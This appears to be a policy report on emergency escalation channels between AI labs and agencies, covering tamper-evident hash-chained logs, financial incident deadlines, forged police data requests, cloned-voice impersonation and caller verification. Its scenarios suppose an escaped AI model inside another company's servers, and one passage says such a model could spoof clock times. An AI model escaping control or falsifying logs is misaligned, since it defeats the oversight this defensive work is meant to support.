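The server's clock seems to be 25.030 seconds ahead on the way out and 24.970 seconds ahead on the way back. The travel time adds to the first figure and subtracts from the second, so their average, 25.000 seconds, is the correction. If one direction is slower than the other, the travel times do not cancel, but the error cannot exceed half the total travel time, here 30 milliseconds. Over the Internet, NTP usually keeps a computer within tens of milliseconds of the correct time.

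Ordinary NTP doesn't prove who sent the answer, so an intruder inside a lab's network could feed the lab's computers a false time, and an escaped model could try the same. Network Time Security, an extension from 2020, lets a computer check the server's identity. A lab could also compare the times from several servers, including one it reaches by a separate route.

Financial regulators already limit how far clocks can be from standard time. The rules for the US consolidated audit trail, a database of stock and options orders, require brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national time standard and exchanges to keep theirs within 100 microseconds. The limit is one second for orders handled by hand. Brokers must also log their clock checks. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 allowed 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders and one second for trades agreed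 by voice. A lab and an agency could reasonably split their rules the same way, with a limit of one second for telephone calls and a far tighter one for the computers that log what a model does, because an agent can take many actions in a second.

India applied a clock rule well beyond finance. In April 2022 its national response team, CERT-In, ordered companies, data centres and government bodies to synchronise their clocks with servers run by two national institutions, or with servers that trace their time to them, and to keep system logs for a rolling 180 days. Synchronised clocks let investigators line up logs from different companies without first working out how far off each clock was.

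If records are deleted after a fixed period, they may be gone before a late inquiry begins. The FAA kept its operations centre recordings for six months, by custom. NEADS delivered its September 11 tapes to the Commission in November 2003, about 26 months after the attacks, and still had them only because its commander had locked them away. A call on an escalation channel should therefore automatically stop the deletion of related logs at both the lab and the agency.

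### Fingerprints that carry forward

Digital logs are easy to alter without leaving a trace. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of Bellcore, the telephone industry's research laboratory, proposed a remedy in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, so the string acts as a fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-256.

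In a hash chain, the log software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule, which writes the time as a number, adds seven times the previous fingerprint, and keeps the last three digits. The entries come from the lab that had no channel in the 3 a.m. example. It learned of the incident at 03:00, reached an agency at 05:15 and got an acknowledgement at 05:50. Later, somebody at the lab changes 05:15 to 03:15, so that the lab seems to have reached the agency after 15 minutes instead of two and a quarter hours.

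| Entry | True time | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab learned | 03:00 | 300 + 7 × 0 = 300 | 300 |
| Lab told agency | 05:15 | 515 + 7 × 300 = 2,615, so 615 | 315 + 7 × 300 = 2,415, so 415 |
| Agency acknowledged | 05:50 | 550 + 7 × 615 = 4,855, so 855 | 550 + 7 × 415 = 3,455, so 455 |

If the forger changes only the time, an inspector who repeats the sum for the middle entry gets 415, but the log has 615. If the forger also replaces 615 with 415, the last entry no longer matches. A careful forger recalculates everything, and the log is then consistent but ends in 455. An inspector can catch this only by knowing that the log used to end in 855, so somebody outside the lab must have a copy of that number.

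The toy sum is also easy to fool. Changing the acknowledgement to 09:50 brings the last fingerprint back to 855. With SHA-256, a forger would have to search for a change that produced the same fingerprint, and no existing computer could finish the search.

### Who keeps the last fingerprint

The agency on the other end of the call is the obvious first choice to sign the lab's fingerprint. After the call, the lab sends its latest fingerprint to the duty officer. The agency adds the time on its own clock and the officer's name, signs the result digitally and returns it. The lab signs it too, and both keep a copy. This is the receipt the engineer in the 3 a.m. example wanted. If the two clocks disagree, the receipt shows both times.

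A lab and an agency might both want to change the record of an incident, for example if the lab called late and the officer then did nothing for hours. An independent timestamping service helps prevent this. Under RFC 3161, an Internet standard from August 2001, a client sends the service a document's fingerprint and gets back a signed statement of the fingerprint and the time. The service never sees the document. It could still sign a false time, a problem that worried Haber and Stornetta. In their scheme, the service also links each client's certificate to the previous client's, so it can't insert a backdated one without breaking the chain. From 1995 Surety, the company they founded, printed a fingerprint each week in the classified pages of The New York Times, so a forger would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper to rewrite the record.

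Certificate Transparency keeps a continuously checkable public record of the certificates that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, created false ones, including one for Google. Google engineers then designed public logs that anyone can add certificates to but nobody can remove them from without being detected. The log software computes a fingerprint of each certificate and combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one remains. In a log of about a million certificates, 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular certificate is included. Monitors check that each new version of the log contains all of the old one. They also compare the versions they have received, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear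 in such logs since 2018.

A public log of AI incident fingerprints would be small and cheap to run by comparison. It would remove the need to trust a single custodian if someone outside the labs and agencies monitored it.

### What a sealed log cannot prove

A lodged fingerprint proves that an entry has not changed since the fingerprint was lodged, but not that the entry was true. The NEADS entry for 9:24 on September 11 was an authentic record made at the time, and as far as anyone knows nobody altered it, although the aircraft it described had already crashed. A hash chain would have preserved the entry, but it would not have prevented the FAA executive from misreading it.

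A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when its author learned the information in it. It stops a lab from claiming to have called earlier than it did. But a lab may also want to claim that it learned of an incident later than it did, because most reporting deadlines run from awareness. An engineer who waits two hours before writing "we have just found out" will still get a valid timestamp. The best defence is probably for the monitoring software to log its alerts automatically and timestamp a fingerprint of the log every few minutes, before anyone knows which alerts will matter.

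Deleting an entry from a chained log breaks the chain, but an entry that was never written leaves no gap. Such omissions tend to come to light through someone else's records. In September 2001 NORAD published a chronology without a notification time for United 93, and the FAA circulated one with the same gap to other government agencies, but the NEADS log and the Cleveland centre's transcript both included the 10:07 call. A telephone company's billing records might similarly reveal a call that a lab and an agency had both chosen not to log.

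### Keeping the content secret

A lab's log of an incident may describe an unfixed flaw or name a victim, and an agency's may be classified. Both can lodge a fingerprint without publishing any of the log, because nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. But outsiders can guess a short, predictable entry and check whether its fingerprint matches. If they suspect that an entry reads "Model inside the servers of" some company at some minute on Sunday, they can try 1,000 companies and 1,440 minutes. A laptop can test all 1.44 million combinations in seconds. To prevent this, the log software adds a long random number to each entry before taking the fingerprint. The lab keeps the number with the entry and gives both to an inspector later.

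Because each entry has its own random number, the lab can disclose one entry and keep the others secret. The inspector recalculates that entry's fingerprint and checks that it fits the chain. An inquiry could then confirm when a lab told an agency about an attack without learning how the attack worked.

If a lab lodges a fingerprint only when it has an emergency, competitors and attackers who see one lodged at 3:20 on a Sunday morning will know that something has happened. The lab should lodge one every hour, whether or not the log contains anything new, just as Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages around the clock.

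A fingerprint can't restore a log that the lab has lost or destroyed. For that, an independent custodian needs an encrypted copy of the log, and someone other than the lab needs a key. Splitting the key between the agency and an auditor would stop either from reading the log alone. An inquiry would then need both to cooperate, so the agreement should oblige them to produce their halves for a court or an official investigation.

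## 2001 to 2025: Emergency contacts and incident deadlines in finance

The September 11 attacks also closed the American stock markets until the following Monday. Many firms in lower Manhattan had lost their offices and phone lines, so regulators had to find someone at a broker before they could ask whether it could still trade. Over the next two decades, financial regulators wrote rules on whom to call and how soon, and have fined firms for calling late.

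### Two names for every broker

FINRA, a self-regulatory body funded by the industry, oversees American brokerage firms. Since 2004 each firm has had to name two emergency contacts. Under FINRA's *4370. Business Continuity Plans and Emergency Contact Information*, at least one must be a senior manager who is also a registered principal, meaning someone qualified to supervise the business. The second must be another principal or a senior manager who knows how the firm operates. A one-person firm can name its lawyer or accountant. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-06* (2019), the requirement is meant to give FINRA a reliable way to reach every firm in an emergency.

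FINRA's *4517. Member Filing and Contact Information Requirements* requires firms to update their contact details promptly, and no later than 30 days after a change. Firms must also review the details each year, within 17 business days after the end of the year. According to FINRA's *Required Annual Review of Contact Information* (2025), the 2025 deadline was 28 January.

Suppose each contact changes job or number once every two years. If the firm always takes the full 30 days to report a change, the entry is wrong for 30 days in every 730, or 4% of the time. If the firm forgets until the annual review, the entry is wrong for six months on average, or a quarter of the time. In that case, both entries would be wrong about 6% of the time if their changes were unrelated, and more often if an office move or a merger changed both at once. With a monthly check, a single entry would be wrong about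 2% of the time.

Neither rule requires the contacts to answer at night, so FINRA's directory lists senior people rather than duty officers. A lab would need both senior contacts and duty officers.

### Who joins the call

The United States has so many financial regulators that they need a way to reach each other. After the September 11 attacks, they formed the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC). According to FBIIC, it has 18 federal and state members, and a Treasury official chairs it. Staff meet monthly, and the heads of the agencies meet three times a year. According to FBIIC's *Mission and History*, the committee sets up secure communications and emergency protocols, and makes sure that each agency has enough people with security clearances, since an officer without one cannot legally receive a classified message in an emergency.

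Firms talk to each other through FS-ISAC, the industry's centre for sharing information about threats. In a major incident it can call members together at short notice to hear from people with direct knowledge of the attack, and it records these calls, according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. It also opens chat channels under the Traffic Light Protocol, usually AMBER for all members and sometimes RED for the firms the incident has hit. Smaller groups of members hold calls without recording them, which probably makes people franker but makes a later inquiry harder. FS-ISAC never passes a member's intelligence to a government without that member's approval.

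Britain has separate arrangements for the authorities and the industry. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury share a response framework with three levels: Monitor, Engage and Escalate. Senior officials take charge at the Escalate level. According to the Bank of England's *Co-ordinating the response to disruption of financial services*, the three authorities agree which of them will lead in each incident, and the NCSC joins if the cause is a cyberattack. A bank therefore doesn't have to work out which authority should be in charge before it calls one.

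The industry's own framework sets out which groups of firms meet and what triggers a meeting. In September 2024 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the authorities and the industry, published a short summary of the framework. According to UK Finance (2024), the banking trade body, it did so because everyone from executives to incident managers needs to understand their part.

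In a disaster, the telephone network may jam. CISA runs two services that give calls priority, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service for landlines and the Wireless Priority Service for mobiles. A user of the landline service dials an access number and enters a personal code, and telephone companies then put the call ahead of ordinary ones for the next free circuit. Banks and exchanges that matter to the wider financial system can enrol. Labs would gain from enrolling too, but priority would not get a call through if the agency's only officer on duty were already on the phone with another lab.

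### What starts the clock

Regulators have also set deadlines for telling them about an incident, and three sets of rules start the clock at different moments.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI (US exchanges and clearing houses) | A responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred | Immediately, with written details within 24 hours | Regular updates, then a final report |
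| US bank rule | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | Within 36 hours | None required |
| DORA (EU financial firms) | The firm classifies the incident as major | Within 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first notice, then a month after the second report |

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) gives firms the least room to choose. Each firm must designate the responsible managers in advance and have procedures for alerting them quickly (eCFR, *Regulation SCI*, 2014). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, can later review what those managers knew and decide that they had a reasonable basis earlier than they claim to conclude that an event had occurred. A firm can skip immediate notice only if it reasonably estimates that the event has little or no impact, and it then reports the event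 in a quarterly summary.

The bank rule gives firms more discretion over when the deadline starts. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), issued by the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC, starts the 36-hour notification period when a bank "determines" that a serious incident has occurred. The regulators had proposed starting it when a bank "believed in good faith" that one had occurred, but commenters called this too subjective. The regulators expect a bank to take a reasonable time to decide, but set no limit. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the evidence appearing.

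The bank rule requires only a phone call or an email saying that an incident has happened, with no form or analysis. The regulators also said that they generally would not take action against a bank that reported by mistake. An escalation channel should offer the same assurance, since a lab's lawyers will otherwise want to be certain of an incident before anyone reports it.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, adds a 24-hour limit that runs from awareness of the incident, but this does not close the gap. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm that takes longer than 24 hours to classify an incident as major has four hours from classification to report it. A firm that classifies at hour 23 therefore has one hour left, while a firm that classifies at hour 25 has until hour 29. The 24-hour limit shortens the deadline only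 for firms that classify between hours 20 and 24. The firm must state when it detected the incident, so a supervisor can at least see that the classification was slow.

DORA's staged reporting is more useful to copy. The first notice needs a short description of the incident, how the firm discovered it, and its origin if known. Firms can leave the incident's start time for the second report and its root causes for the third. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that require a finished analysis. The second report is due even if nothing has changed, so a supervisor doesn't have to guess whether a silent firm has no news or is too overwhelmed to report.

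The 72 hours originally ran from classification. After firms complained, the EU's financial supervisors started the clock at the first notice instead, which gave firms up to 24 more hours, according to the Council of the EU. The change creates a small incentive to delay, because a firm that gives notice after one hour must file its second report three hours sooner than a firm that waits four hours. An urgent call to a duty officer should not start the clock for formal reports, or labs will have a reason to delay the call.

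### One intrusion under three rules

On Thursday 15 April 2021 another company warned Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that attackers might have compromised a device its staff used for remote login. On Friday afternoon ICE's security team found malicious code on the device. The team alerted senior executives and hired an outside firm to investigate, but it did not tell the compliance staff at the exchanges, whose job was to notify the SEC. The compliance staff learned of the incident on Tuesday 20 April and decided the same day that its impact was negligible. On Thursday 22 April SEC staff contacted ICE on their own initiative. These dates come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024). ICE settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

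The table shows when notice would have been due if the clock had started on Friday, when the team confirmed the intrusion, or on Tuesday, when compliance staff assessed it. The order gives no exact hours, so the start times of 15:00 on Friday and 10:00 on Tuesday are assumptions. Only Regulation SCI applied to ICE's exchanges at the time. The other two rows show the deadlines if the firm had been subject to those rules and had judged the intrusion serious enough to report.

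| Rule | Clock starts Friday 15:00 | Clock starts Tuesday 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI, written notice | Saturday 15:00 | Wednesday 10:00 |
| US bank rule | Sunday 03:00 | Wednesday 22:00 |
| DORA, first notice | Friday 19:00 | Tuesday 14:00 |

If the clock starts at the same moment under every rule, the earliest and latest deadlines are 32 hours apart. Moving the start from Friday to Tuesday shifts every deadline by 91 hours, almost three times as much. A legislature that debates 24 or 36 hours without defining when the clock starts therefore leaves the larger source of variation unresolved.

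The SEC counted the reporting deadline from Friday, and ICE paid a $10 million penalty. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said that "four days can be an eternity" and that receiving several reports from different firms would let the agency act to protect the market (SEC (2024)). Cybersecurity Dive reported that two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called the penalty an overreaction to a single minor incident.

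The commissioners have a point about the harm. If the compliance staff had reasonably judged the impact negligible on Friday afternoon, the exchanges could have waited until 30 July to report it. The offence was spending four days unsure without telling the SEC. That is still worth punishing if the SEC mainly wants to spot patterns, because no single firm can tell whether the same flaw has hit its competitors. In this case the SEC had already heard about similar flaws elsewhere, so the missing notice probably did little harm.

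ICE's incident plan caused much of the delay. Under the plan, any intrusion was potentially reportable at once, but email alerts went to the exchanges' compliance staff only for incidents rated "high" or "critical". On Friday the team had rated this one "medium". A lab should decide whether to call based on the type of event, such as a model reaching a system outside its test environment, because severity is hard to judge in the first hour.

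### What the exercises found

Finance rehearses its crisis calls more than most industries. SIFMA, the trade body for American securities firms, runs an exercise called Quantum Dawn every two years. In November 2023, more than 1,000 people from over 170 financial institutions in more than 20 countries practiced responding to the failure of an outside company that the industry uses to trade US government debt, according to KnowledgeLeader's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report*. Mondo Visione's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026) describes the 2025 exercise, which combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a central piece of market infrastructure and a state-sponsored cyberattack. Overlapping crises are a good test of a channel because the same few people have to handle all of them.

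Governments also rehearse for emergencies. In April 2024, 23 financial authorities from the G7 countries practised coordinating their responses to a cyberattack that hit all of them, according to Counter Terror Business' *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise* (2024). The Bank of England's SIMEX exercises bring British firms and authorities together, and the 2024 scenario was an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and restart. The Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announced the exercise but did not include findings.

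Earlier British results are more informative. The 2018 exercise found that the industry's shared framework for crisis communications had significantly improved how firms communicated as a group, according to Data Protection Report (2019). In a 2024 cyber test, participants understood the sector's response framework well but warned that customer relationship managers and other "first responders" inside firms might not know it, the Bank of England reported. ICE's delay was similar in that the people who found the intrusion did not bring in the people who knew whom to call.

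These findings are the organisers' and participants' own judgements. Exercises with a fixed date and participant list are also much better evidence of how people behave once they are on the call than of whether anyone would answer on an ordinary Sunday night.

### Complaints about duplicate reports

A large bank may have to report one incident to several authorities. The federal bank rule sets a 36-hour limit, while New York's financial regulator and the EU's data protection law both set 72-hour limits. Of the 35 comments on the proposed federal rule, four opposed it as burdensome or duplicative. Others asked for a single portal or a joint notification process. Federal regulators kept the rule and replied that a bank could comply by calling its usual supervisor.

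That reply has merit, because most of the burden comes from filling in different forms, and a call without a form adds only minutes. But a call doesn't reduce the work of the longer reports, and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry body, has asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, to encourage more uniform reporting. The EU designed DORA's time limits to be consistent across all kinds of financial firm. In Britain the three regulators consulted jointly from December 2024 and published a single regime for reporting operational incidents on 18 March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

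### How much of this would work for AI labs

The directory is the easiest part to copy. FINRA has to keep track of more than 3,000 firms, while six labs with two contacts each would make a list of 12 names. An agency could call all 12 people every week and could include every lab in one conference call.

A bank in trouble can also call the officials who examine it every year, and they know it well enough to tell an unusual message from a routine one. They can punish a bank that doesn't call. AI labs have no equivalent supervisors, and a voluntary contact list may become unreliable as the UN's directory did, where fewer than two thirds of contacts answered a test email in time. Several jurisdictions passed laws from 2023 onward that require reports of AI incidents, but passing a law doesn't produce officials who have years of experience with the companies.

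The definitions in the banking rules are the part least suited to AI labs. A bank must report an incident that disrupts its operations, or is reasonably likely to. If a thief copies a lab's model weights, the lab's service keeps running normally, so a rule based on the banking definition would probably miss one of the most serious incidents a lab could suffer. An exemption for minor impact has a similar flaw, because the damage from an escaped model happens on other people's computers.

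Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of criteria on ten AI incidents and variations of them. They argue that developers may see the triggering event but not the resulting harm, so stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control should trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm. They borrow a rule from DORA, under which firms must count incidents with the same root cause together. A lab whose models had escaped from the same faulty test environment ten times, with little damage each time, would then report one serious incident instead of ten trivial ones.

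## 2021 to 2025: Impostors on emergency channels and how callers are verified

A broker's contact list shows a regulator whom to call, but it does little to prove a caller's identity. Technology companies faced this problem in 2021 on lines they already kept open to the police around the clock.

### Forged emergency requests

American police who want a user's data from a company such as Apple or Meta normally need a subpoena or a search warrant. In an emergency data request, an officer instead states that somebody will be hurt or killed unless the company hands over the data quickly. No judge reviews the request, and the company decides whether to comply. Meta and Snap monitor their request systems 24 hours a day.

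From January 2021, hackers sent forged requests through hacked police email accounts in several countries, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). Some had forged signatures of real or invented officers. The hackers may have copied the wording from genuine requests they found in the accounts. In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to the hackers, who used such data to harass people.

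Discord, a chat service, also complied with a forged request. Its staff had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, and learned only later that a hacker was using the account.

The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022), so company staff could not know every officer who wrote to them. They also had to work fast. Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020, about six a day, and provided data for 93% of them. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021, about 120 a day, and provided some data for 77%. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that Verizon was receiving almost 200 a day by the second half of 2023. If hackers had forged one in a hundred of those, Verizon would have received about 360 fakes in six months.

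Criminals sold the method as a service. One seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies about the trade in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024). It cited a forged international request to PayPal about a supposed child trafficking case. The request included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it.

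The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and to check that the laws cited fit the country the request came from. If doubts remained, it advised contacting both the sender and the authority the sender claimed to represent. Contacting the sender alone would have failed in Discord's case because the reply would have gone to the hacker.

Kodex, a company founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, runs a shared portal through which police send requests to about 60 companies. It scores officials on their history of valid requests. In one year, 485 (30%) of the 1,597 emergency requests it handled failed a second check, though some may have been genuine requests from officers who could not complete the check. TechSpot reported that hackers once used stolen police accounts to send requests through Kodex before it locked them out, and that over 80% of the companies Kodex reviewed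 still accept requests by email.

Verifying callers is easier for half a dozen labs and one agency desk, which can meet in person to exchange phone numbers and codes. Apple could never do that with 18,000 police forces. But an impostor on a line between labs and an agency could ask for more than a customer's address, such as the details of an unfixed flaw or the shutdown of a model that hospitals use.

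### Officials with cloned voices

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages that seemed to come from senior American officials. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) recounts that news broke the same month that someone had contacted politicians and executives while posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from Wiles's phone, and some people who took calls heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number.

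In July the State Department told its embassies that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

The impersonations went back to at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). The impostors usually began with a text message on a topic the target knew well, and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. There they might ask for an introduction, a passport copy or a login code that would give them the target's contact list. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a conversation, but anyone can open an account under Rubio's name. A duty officer should therefore refuse to move a call to any number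 or app the caller proposes.

### Whether listeners can tell

Several experiments have tested whether people can detect cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran the one closest to a duty officer's problem, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month to clone the voices of 220 Americans from recordings of two answers each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips were of the same person. When one clip was a real person and the other was that person's clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. Listeners seldom mistook two real people with similar voices for the same person.

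Recognising a familiar voice is therefore weak evidence of who is calling. Suppose 10 of every 100 calls come from impostors using cloned voices. An officer who trusts familiar voices accepts all 90 genuine calls and eight of the fake ones, so impostors still make up about 8% of accepted calls, down from 10% of all calls.

Other listeners judged whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to another 300 people. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments through an online game with clips from 138 speech systems. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played each listener 20 real voices and 20 clones, once each. The table shows how often listeners were wrong.

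| Study | Listeners | AI voices taken for real | Real voices taken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 33% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 36% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 44% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time in each column. Müller and Choong's figure for AI voices is lower partly because their mix included older systems; listeners missed 39% of the fakes from commercial services.

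Mistaking real voices for fakes matters just as much on an emergency line. When Müller ran the same game with other colleagues in 2021, players rejected 27% of real clips, compared with 36% in 2026. Success at spotting fakes barely changed between the two. An officer who has read about cloned voices might hang up on a real engineer who sounds strained at 3 a.m.

Knowing the speaker may not help listeners detect a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies. Listeners were right 60% to 80% of the time in five of them, but less often in several others. In one of those, participants who knew a professor's voice identified its clone only 37% of the time. Ivory and colleagues found that listeners were slightly more likely to be confident when they were wrong about a voice.

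Practice improves accuracy modestly. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who were shown the answer each time, improved from 67% accuracy in the first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, then levelled off. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their answers.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) also found that listeners to simulated scam calls were right only 37.5% of the time. But the study had just 22 listeners, and its AI voices did not imitate particular people.

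None of these experiments tested a duty officer on a live call. A live impostor has to answer unexpected questions in the cloned voice, which is harder than playing a prepared clip. But most of the listeners knew that some voices were fake, and an officer on an ordinary night has less reason to be suspicious.

Software detects fake voices better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only 84% of the time on fakes from one recent family of systems, and such detectors often fail on systems they were not trained on. If it wrongly flagged 5.5% of genuine calls, a desk that takes two calls a day would see about 40 false alarms a year. A detector could prompt an extra check, but neither a detector nor an officer's judgment of the voice should decide whether a caller is genuine.

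### What each defence stops and misses

In a callback, the person who receives a call rings back on a number agreed beforehand. This defeats a cloned voice or a faked caller ID, because the impostor isn't at the number on file. It fails if the number is out of date or if an intruder has diverted the lab's phones. The receiver should ring back from a second phone, because on some telephone systems a caller who doesn't hang up can keep the line open, and the callback then goes to the impostor.

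In a challenge-and-response check, both sides hold the same printed sheet of numbered rows, each with a random word. One person gives a row number, the other reads out the word, and both cross it off. An impostor with a cloned voice can't answer without the sheet. People without a sheet have to improvise questions. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped a cloned-voice call by asking one, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. Random words are safer than personal questions because an impostor can research personal facts, especially after stealing someone's messages.

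A caller who gives the right word from a code sheet may still be an impostor. Suppose an impostor calls a lab, claiming to be the agency, and the lab asks for the word in row 17. The impostor can call the real agency, claiming to be the lab, ask for the same word and pass the answer on. Callback prevents this because the lab hangs up and calls the agency itself, which cuts the impostor out of the conversation.

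**Hardware keys and signed messages.** A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret number and uses it to prove the owner's identity to a computer. It works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. The FBI recommended login methods of this kind in 2024. A key would have made a stolen police password much harder to use, but criminals were also selling hacked accounts with their cookies, the files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid cookie can skip the login. A lab's staff should therefore use the key to sign each urgent message as well as to log in, and exchange public keys in advance, as computer emergency teams do. Signatures cannot protect against an insider, or against malware that shows the engineer one message and signs another.

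An agency can ask a second person at the lab to confirm the call, which protects against one stolen account or one dishonest employee. Under its guidelines, Apple may similarly contact an officer's supervisor. The confirmation gives no protection if the caller supplies the second person's number, or if both people use the same hacked email system.

Each row on the sheet can also have a duress code, a second word that means "I am being forced to make this call". Whoever hears it carries on as normal and quietly alerts security. Every other defence fails in this case, because the right person is using the right phone and code. The threat need not be physical. TechSpot reported one hacking group's claim that it was offering to remove an American deputy's personal data from the internet if the deputy rented out police access. A duress code does not help if the caller is too frightened to use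 it or has willingly sold access, and a tired officer may read the wrong word by mistake.

A lab with an intruder in its network may have lost its email, internet phones and staff directory at once. The intruder can read messages, change the agency's number in the directory, and find enough recorded meetings to clone an engineer's voice. The lab therefore needs an out-of-band route, with mobile phones that don't depend on its network and printed phone numbers and code sheets in a safe. The separate phones keep the intruder from listening, but the lab still needs the codes to verify who is calling.

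### How nuclear plants verify a warning

The NRC, whose operations centre takes emergency calls from American nuclear plants, has put several of these defences into practice. After September 11 it needed a way to warn plants of approaching aircraft. A plant that believes such a warning turns off lights, moves equipment and sends workers to shelter, so a single hoax call could cause a lot of disruption. A rule published in March 2009, section 50.54(hh)(1) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires plants to have procedures for verifying these warnings. According to eCFR, the new rules for advanced reactors include the same duty.

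NRC's *Inspection of Procedures and Processes for Responding to Potential Aircraft Threats* (2012) gives inspectors the details. A plant should check every warning with the NRC's operations centre, whether the first call came from the police, the aviation authority or the air force, so it doesn't need a separate code for each of them. The NRC prefers an authentication code, but a plant may instead keep the caller on the line and ring the centre on another phone. Staff must keep the codes in the control room, within easy reach but seen only by people who need them.

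NRC's *Track of Interest* gives a call sequence and sample script for warning a plant about a suspicious aircraft. After the air defence command NORAD reports the aircraft, the NRC's duty officer records the facts and rings the plant on its direct line. The officer's first sentence gives the purpose of the call and the code ("CDEC" in the sample). The officer then describes the aircraft, says when and from which direction it may arrive, and asks the plant to assess the information and protect the public. The officer also warns other plants within 100 miles.

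If the four letters are random, an impostor has one chance in 456,976 of guessing them. The code takes about two seconds to read, while a callback can take minutes, and on September 11 the military had only a minute or two of warning about American 77. But a spoken code has to change after each use, because anyone who overhears it can repeat it.

During a warning, the plant must stay in continuous contact with its sources. It may drop the other sources only once it is talking to the NRC's centre and has confirmed that the centre is passing on the same information. Inspectors were told to check that the control room had enough people and phones for this, preferably by watching an exercise, or otherwise by doing interviews and walking through the plant.

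AI labs could copy the single point of verification. A lab might hear about a stolen model from the FBI, the NSA, CISA or the victim. If it confirmed every warning with one agency desk, it would have to keep only one code sheet and one phone number current.

### One call, step by step

In the 3 a.m. example, the lab with a good channel reached the agency at 03:10 and had an acknowledgement by 03:15. The call below takes place within those five minutes. Both sides hold a code sheet with separate rows for the lab and the agency. Each row has a normal word and a duress word.

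1. At 03:10 the engineer rings the agency on a mobile phone that doesn't use the lab's network, dialling the number on a printed card. The duty officer answers, and both ends record the call.
2. The engineer names the lab and says that one of its models seems to be inside another company's servers. The officer logs the warning as unverified and pages an AI specialist.
3. The officer keeps the engineer on the line and uses a second phone to ring the lab's own duty officer, on the number held on file. The lab's officer confirms that the engineer is making the call on the lab's behalf.
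4. The agency's officer picks a row from the lab's half of the sheet, and the lab's officer reads out the word.
5. The lab's officer picks a row from the agency's half, and the agency's officer reads out the word. Both cross off the used rows.
6. At 03:13 the agency's officer marks the warning as verified and joins the two calls. The engineer names the affected company and describes the program the model left behind, and the officer repeats the main points.
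7. At 03:15 the officer gives the time and a reference number. The lab's officer sends a signed written summary from a separate device, and the agency returns a signed receipt.

If nobody answers in step 3, the officer tries the next contact and asks the engineer for a word from the sheet. If the engineer has no sheet and the officer can't reach a colleague, the engineer remains unverified, but the officer stays on the line and keeps trying the lab's other numbers.

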